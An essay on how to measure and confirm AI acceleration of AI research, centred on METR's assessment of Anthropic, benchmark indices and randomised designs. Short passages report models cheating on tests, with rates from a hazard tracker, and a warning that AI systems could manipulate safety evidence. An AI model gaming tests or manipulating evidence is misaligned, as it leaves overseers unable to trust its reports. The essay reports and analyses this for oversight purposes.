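*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the whole process as a loop in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Unlike a correlation, which describes how reliably one step leads to the next, an elasticity describes how much of a gain gets through. A gain that passes through two links with elasticities of 0.5 each shrinks to about a quarter of its size. In a note about this work, METR (2026) calls the effect of better models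 on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop. METR discusses several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What "twice as fast" means

A claim that AI is improving twice as fast depends on how one measures improvement. In this invented example, a new model comes out each year and can do every task up to a certain length:

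| Year | Longest task (hours) | Doublings since year 1 | Score on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 90% |

The length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling at a steady rate, so it grows by more hours with each doubling. Gains in the benchmark score are slowing only because the benchmark's designers happened to include many tasks of one to two hours and few longer ones.

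AI research acceleration avoids part of this problem because it compares times rather than scores. But researchers have to estimate how long the same progress would have taken without AI by extrapolating an earlier trend, and the estimate depends on the scale they use, since a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

Claims about people's productivity are ambiguous too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain from one of its models. On one reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast without it. A much weaker reading is that staff produce four times as much of whatever AI makes easy.

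The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses the problem of units by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assume that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

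A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73 percent and a model two units more capable scores 88 percent, so equal steps in capability bring smaller gains as scores approach 100 percent. A computer finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can be placed on the same scale as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

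The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and the published index rescales the numbers. A model with twice the score is therefore not twice as capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Saying that scores are rising twice as fast does make sense, but this measures acceleration only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress, which the method assumes.

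That assumption has some support. The scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.85, so a fixed step on the index corresponds roughly to a fixed number of doublings in time horizon. But Schultzberg's warning about pooling applies, since the comparison covers models of very different ability and both measures rise over time. A single number also does not show specialisation. Anthropic's models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

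Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration in their own data and found that the best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Even a real acceleration could have a cause other than AI helping researchers. Models that reason at length before answering appeared later in 2024, and Ho and colleagues think these probably explain why progress then exceeded the earlier trend.

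The index also gives a rough estimate of how much research contributes to better models. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year even if the computing power used for training had not grown. If algorithms improved twice as fast and computing power grew as before, the best models would improve by about 0.85 units a year, only about 1.5 times as fast.

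Putting these estimates together gives a very rough idea of what the eightfold rise in code might mean for the models themselves, if algorithms improve in proportion to the pace of research:

| Increase in | Counting all the code | With Rush's discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8 times | 2.5 times |
| Researchers' output | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Pace of research, with the same computing power | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
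| Pace of model improvement | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

The last row is especially uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, which would put the 1.4 anywhere between 1.1 and 1.7. The calculation also covers only one pass round the loop, so it leaves out any further speed-up from the resulting better models.

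## What the measurements of AI research acceleration show

AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially at Anthropic, the company with the most published evidence. The closest study so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

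Most of the other evidence measures the pace of research less directly. Benchmarks measure what a model can do alone, while staff estimates and counts of code describe what people produce with it. A randomised trial can show how much AI changes the time a task takes, but not whether the whole company works faster.

### Time horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

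Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). By early 2026 models had nearly saturated even an expanded set, so METR needed harder tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR takes a task's length to be the average time of the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the times were consistently too long or too short across all tasks, by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12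 to 62 hours.

A reliable doubling time doesn't show whether progress is speeding up, because some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anthropic reports that its models' time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, so most of that year's doublings were easy ones. If the doubling time has stayed the same or shortened since, progress has sped up by more than the plot suggests.

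The speed-up may be limited to certain kinds of work. In April 2026 Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth measure, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had too little early data to rule one out.

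### Tasks that need judgment

Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking and which results to trust. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues report, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

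Tests of individual models show the same unevenness. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) later found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

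Anthropic has some evidence that its models' research judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, and had different models propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, rated the November 2025 model's proposal better than the researcher's actual choice 51 percent of the time, and the April 2026 model's 64 percent. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The rise between models is more informative, provided the Claude judge isn't biased toward answers from models like itself.

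*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released on the use of AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in-house, and 41 times as long as Google's. The 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the two were growing at the same rate, benchmarks would still be a fair guide to the pace of progress, with in-house horizons about 18 months behind.

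### When a passing score is not useful work

Code that passes a benchmark's automated tests may still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, who have to read it and build on it later. In March 2026 METR reported that many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard test based on real bugs, would not be good enough to merge into the project. Models' scores on this benchmark rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, so part of that rise came from code that was not usable.

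This gap may be closing. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human-written code there in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree.

Models can also pass a test by cheating. Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures how often they do so in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, so we can't subtract them from a benchmark score. They suggest that cheating explains little of what the strongest models achieve, and possibly a good deal of what some others achieve. If each new model cheats more than the last, scores will also rise faster than ability.

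*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 examples of systems that did well on standard measures and then disappointed in use. In one, code generators with high benchmark scores introduced security flaws in nearly 40 percent of their solutions. In another, a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's tests but missed 67 percent of cases.

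The collection shows that the problem occurs in many fields, but not how often. Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for failures, and several of their examples, including the sepsis model, are older systems of a different type from today's language models. In one group of cases that is particularly relevant to research, people who rely on AI can finish tasks sooner while their skills decline. A company that measured only finished tasks would not notice the decline until it needed those skills.

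### Proofs and rewritten software

Some of AI's recent achievements are valuable in themselves, so nobody has to infer their value from a score. In November 2026 a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean, a program that checks each logical step, has verified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it. The same month OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Lean also verified one of the solutions, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

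Engineers have also used AI to rewrite large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer who did most of that work, with a team's support, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the project was three to seven times as fast, and the saving in labour would be larger.

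These results show that AI models are good at more than benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, partly because people publish the successes and seldom count the failed attempts. The work also had an unusually clear goal. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and an old program defines what its replacement has to do. But an AI researcher with an idea for training a better model often has to run an expensive experiment to learn whether it works.

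Some AI research has clear goals, and models do very well at it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model sped up the code threefold on average, and in April 2026 a newer one sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

In a larger test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents did real research, designing every experiment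 themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the small-scale score was only a partial predictor of the full-scale result.

### Code volume and staff estimates

Figures on the output of Anthropic's staff come closer to measuring the outcome, because they describe people using AI on their actual work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. The news outlet Infobae, citing Anthropic's October securities filing, reports that code per person was about eight times its earlier level in the second quarter and more than 45 times its 2024 level in the third. It also reports that Claude's share of the code was over 90 percent in September.

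With 45 times as much code, Kwa's simple formula gives a researcher uplift of $45^{0.5}$, or 6.7. This estimate is much more sensitive to the assumed elasticity between coding and other work than the one for eight times as much code, ranging from 3.7 to 12 as the elasticity goes from 0.5 to 2. A more than fivefold jump in one quarter is hard to take at face value. Anthropic had cautioned against taking even the eightfold figure literally, and Kwa had warned that code could become bloated once researchers no longer had time to read it. Such bloat would be proxy drift caused by the tools whose effect the line count is supposed to measure.

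Staff can judge the value of their own work, which line counts don't measure. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

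A survey by METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes with AI, while value is what the worker, the team or its leaders would consider worthwhile. The two differ when AI mainly adds low-value work. The 349 respondents reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to think this estimate may be too high.

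In a September 2026 post, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the estimate shares a weakness with the test of research judgment.

### The 2025 developer trial and its follow-up

The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had reduced their completion time by about 20 percent, but it had increased it by about 20 percent.

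The trial tested models that are long out of date, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to developers' inexperience with AI tools, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic. The trial is still relevant as a check on self-reports. If Anthropic's staff overrated AI's help by the same factor of 1.5, their fourfold estimate would fall to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, but 2.7 is close to Kwa's estimate from code volume.

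By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that recent models do speed developers up, but it had also concluded that the trial's design no longer worked. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. This left tasks where AI helped less, so the raw result probably understated the gain. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to define the time spent on any single task.

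Confirmatory drug trials have the same recruitment problem once the drug is on sale. In AI, randomised evidence became hard to collect just as the effect seems to have become large.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR therefore tried to measure the pace of progress inside a company. Its staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it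 use its models for free for the work.

The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
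| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at its earlier rate. This figure depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added.

METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

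The design resembles a drug trial that has no control group and compares its patients with those treated in earlier years. Anything else that changed in October 2025 could have contributed to the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warnings that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow and that its newer models may be overfitted to benchmarks, meaning they do better on those tests than on similar work elsewhere.

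The benchmarks in the index are also increasingly saturated. Such an index counts a rise from 97 to 98 percent ten times as much as a rise from 50 to 51 percent. This is reasonable if the test is perfect, but a few faulty questions can shift the result a lot when scores are near 100 percent.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a single large jump, when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. If there was both a jump and faster growth, the current pace is less than 1.9 times the earlier one, because the jump won't necessarily happen again.

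### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

All the figures in that table except METR's overall judgment rest on benchmark scores, so they have the weaknesses of a proxy. METR used other evidence to attribute the acceleration to AI. It could see how much computing power Anthropic had used for training, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. With the 1.4 estimate, the result is about 1.3.

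METR had no decisive evidence for the 80 percent, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Outsiders can examine the benchmark part of the argument but not most of the rest, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. METR's judgment deserves some weight because METR saw much more than it could publish. But its figure for AI's share is one small team's informed opinion, and a second team could not yet check it.

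METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. If computing power for training grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms,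 labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of two to three. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is that labour has become about ten times as productive, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

Cotra points out that this fits informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, in which staff put their uplift at around 12 times. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. A tenfold uplift is four times Kwa's July estimate of 2.5. Code output rose sharply after July, which explains some of the difference. The table below applies the rough calculation used earlier for the eightfold rise to each quarter's code output, with all code counted at full value.

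| Quarter | Code per person, relative to the earlier level | Implied researcher uplift | Implied pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Summer 2026 | 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.0 times |

The implied pace for the summer matches METR's estimate, but METR measured a whole year, and the average over the four quarters is only about 1.5. On these assumptions, the extra code explains roughly half of the acceleration in the index. Discounting low-value code would reduce that share. AI's help with other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, would add to the share explained, as would better code at the same volume. The remainder could also come from changes unrelated to AI, or from an index that overstates the models' improvement.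 The published figures are too coarse to separate these explanations.

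## How a claim of research acceleration could be confirmed

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast rests on a before-and-after comparison and on evidence that METR could not publish. In medicine, a result like that would justify a confirmatory trial. An AI company could run a similar trial, and the easiest useful version would be to give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the other teams get it.

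Such an experiment can measure what AI does for a team, but not how fast the whole company is progressing. Outsiders need the company's records to measure that, and they can currently see them only with the company's permission. How much confirmation someone needs depends on what they want to do with the claim.

### Naming the outcome in advance

A drug trial's protocol fixes the main endpoint before anyone sees the results, so the company can't pick a flattering one afterwards. The closest equivalent in AI is a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline AI progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, more computing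 power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a baseline year, or ninefold together. Doubling that pace would bring a gain of $9 \times 9 = 81$ times in one year.

The new pace has to be double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. This stops the company from mistaking recovery from a slow period for acceleration, which is a risk in METR's comparison. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

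But the definition doesn't fix the measure of progress, the method of analysis or the confidence required. METR's estimates from a single index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so a company that chose its method after seeing the data could report a figure above or below the threshold. Writing a stricter protocol would take little effort, but the chosen benchmark may be saturated within a year, and then someone has to change the protocol. Publishing results under both the old and new definitions would show whether the change affected the answer.

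Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers the current wording of the AI research threshold acceptable, but expects that if any leading laboratory crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing.

Anthropic has a more specific test, CoBench, for whether a model could replace its researchers. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company thinks a model that scored 85 percent could replace its research staff, and its August report gives a score of 62.8 percent for an internal model. Setting the threshold in advance is good practice, but nobody can check whether 85 percent is the right threshold until a model reaches it.

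### Randomising who gets the new model

METR's developer trials randomised individual tasks, and the design broke down when some developers refused to work without AI. A company could instead randomise whole projects, with half using current models and half using models from a year earlier, and ask all its research staff to take part. Judges who don't know which models a project used would decide when it had reached a goal set at the start.

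Suppose projects with current models take a month on average, and project times commonly vary by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural log of project time). The table shows roughly how many projects would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a speed-up, and how much time the company would lose on the projects that use older models.

| True speed-up from current models | Projects in each group | Time lost (project-months) |
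|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 200 | 50 |
| 1.5 times | 60 | 30 |
| 2 times | 21 | 21 |
| 3 times | 9 | 18 |

With a larger speed-up, the company loses more time on each project in the comparison group but needs fewer of those projects. Losing 21 project-months would hurt a company racing its competitors, though a large laboratory could absorb the loss.

The result could still be wrong in either direction. Teams with older models would use shared code that colleagues had written with newer ones, which would make the newer models look less helpful than they are. Teams with newer models might run more experiments and take computing time from the rest, which would make those models look more helpful than they'd be if everyone had them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set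 up, and now try far more ideas. Not every team can do that at once with a fixed supply of computing power.

A staggered release would be easier to run. Companies already use new models internally before selling them, so they could give each one to teams in random order over, say, six weeks. Every team would get the model soon, and no team would lose a tool it already had. Six weeks is too short to see whether a team chose a better research direction, so this design would mostly detect faster coding and experiments.

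Either study has to start before the laboratory needs the answer. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval because recruitment gets harder once a drug is on sale. Recruiting researchers for a study of a model also gets harder once they depend on it. A laboratory could use the staggered release for every new model, so that results already exist when a dispute about acceleration begins. It could still abandon the study partway, as Biogen did with aducanumab, unless it had promised an outside body that it would finish.

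### Comparable changes, audits and an expiry date

Companies don't release enough major models to establish a trial-level association, but they change their tools often. A laboratory could, for example, test each update to its coding agent in a randomised trial and measure the effect on both a benchmark and finished research work. After enough updates, it would know how well the effect on the benchmark predicts the effect on research.

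Even with a good association, most changes would still need a direct test. In Schultzberg's example of an AI support agent, the true $R^2$ across past changes is 0.6. On that example's figures, if the company accepts at most a 5 percent risk of adopting a change that doesn't help customers, a change would have to raise the score by about 3.8 percentage points to skip the test. Only about 7 percent of changes would qualify. The calculation also assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones. That assumption fails for a model far better than any before it, which is the case people most want to judge.

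Schultzberg points out that if a company relies on a score and stops measuring outcomes for changes that score highly, the link between score and outcome can weaken for those changes without anyone noticing. The remedy is to pick some of them at random and test them anyway.

A laboratory that tracks acceleration by code volume could do the same by drawing 100 merged changes at random and having senior engineers check three months later whether anyone had needed them. This would take perhaps a few days of work and estimate the useful share to within about 10 percentage points. It would also test Rush's guess that about half of AI-written code has very little value. People, rather than AI systems, should do at least some of the judging, because Anthropic warns in its recommendations to the industry that AI systems may by this stage do much of the research behind risk assessments and might manipulate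 the evidence.

A finding about acceleration should also expire, perhaps after six months or when the next major model comes into internal use. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and the company's code output then multiplied over the summer. METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's time, so repeating it twice a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic, which reportedly has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The larger burden is probably the time required of Anthropic's own researchers.

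Deadlines get missed, as the FDA's confirmatory trials show, so the rules also have to cover what happens when a finding expires. If a company's last finding was that it had not reached a safety threshold, the cautious default is to treat the threshold as reached until someone checks again.

### What outside reviewers can see

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if its maker doesn't supply adequate data, but METR can examine only what a company agrees to show it, on terms the company accepts.

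Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low, but the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

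In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, METR published a separate review of how Anthropic had assessed the risk of its models acting against people's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic allowed the review to be published without redactions.

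In the November assessment of acceleration, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers where Anthropic had removed something important. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

### The August report in public and in private

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private report's figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would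 have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was accurate in that it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But readers could not have guessed from it that one indicator came within 2 percent of the threshold of 2, or that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Much of the spin in drug trial reports also consists of accurate statements that leave a misleading impression.

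Despite the difference, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, though it finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Mowshowitz reports that by November Cotra had read METR's public assessment and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

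### The redactions

Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's most informative evidence. According to METR, Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR did not endorse this reason, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to work faster.

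The reason is plausible, since publishing a technique that has doubled one company's pace could speed up everyone else, which people worried about acceleration should want to avoid. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

Drug regulators handle a similar conflict by reading trade secrets that they don't publish. A second team could examine METR's unredacted evidence under the same confidentiality and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. This would take another half-year of someone's time and add some risk of a leak. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would not require the company's consent, but it would reveal the details to more people.

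### A threshold met on expected progress

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. According to the document describing Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model had not met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the announcement concerned where Anthropic's research is heading rather than a single model.

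Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. That experience is a good argument for acting on expectations, because the research that produced faster progress is over by the time benchmark scores show it.

Acting on a forecast is much like accelerated approval, except that nobody outside the company can check the prediction. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish forecasts for future models. Anthropic could give METR its forecasts now and let METR publish them, along with the results, once the forecasts no longer help competitors. This would take almost no effort and would show over time whether Anthropic's forecasts are reliable.

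Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and for misconduct by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, systematically test its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested expert. Writing about the August report, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to completing these measures and that they would not be enough anyway. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

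### Motives to overstate and to understate

A drug company almost always gains from a claim that its drug works, but whether an AI company gains from a claim of research acceleration depends on its audience.

Anthropic has reasons to overstate its research acceleration to investors and recruits. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such offering ever, when METR published its findings. As Mowshowitz reads the original prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors who believe in that plan will pay more for shares if they see evidence that it is working. Researchers may also prefer to join the laboratory that seems furthest ahead.

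Safety rules and regulators give the company reasons to understate how much AI is speeding up its research. Meeting a safety threshold brings expensive duties and public scrutiny, and evidence of rapid acceleration strengthens the case for laws that would slow the company down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He may have meant it, though an industry-wide slowdown would also hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone.

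Anthropic's statements don't show which motive is stronger. The August wording understated the private evidence in a safety document, where an understatement would be convenient, but one example can't show intent. In the November determination, Anthropic warned investors of a risk and also told them that the business plan was on course. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by discounting every company claim equally. It is more useful to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells safety reviewers about the same period, and to check the underlying numbers where the two differ.

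METR has weaker incentives of its own. It lives on donations, but it needs the companies' cooperation to continue the work.

### How much proof each use needs

Suppose a government is deciding whether to take a precaution against rapid acceleration. If the acceleration isn't real, the precaution wastes $C_{\text{false}}$. If it is real and the government does nothing, the avoidable harm is $C_{\text{miss}}$. With a probability $p$ that the acceleration is real, the precaution is worthwhile when

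$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

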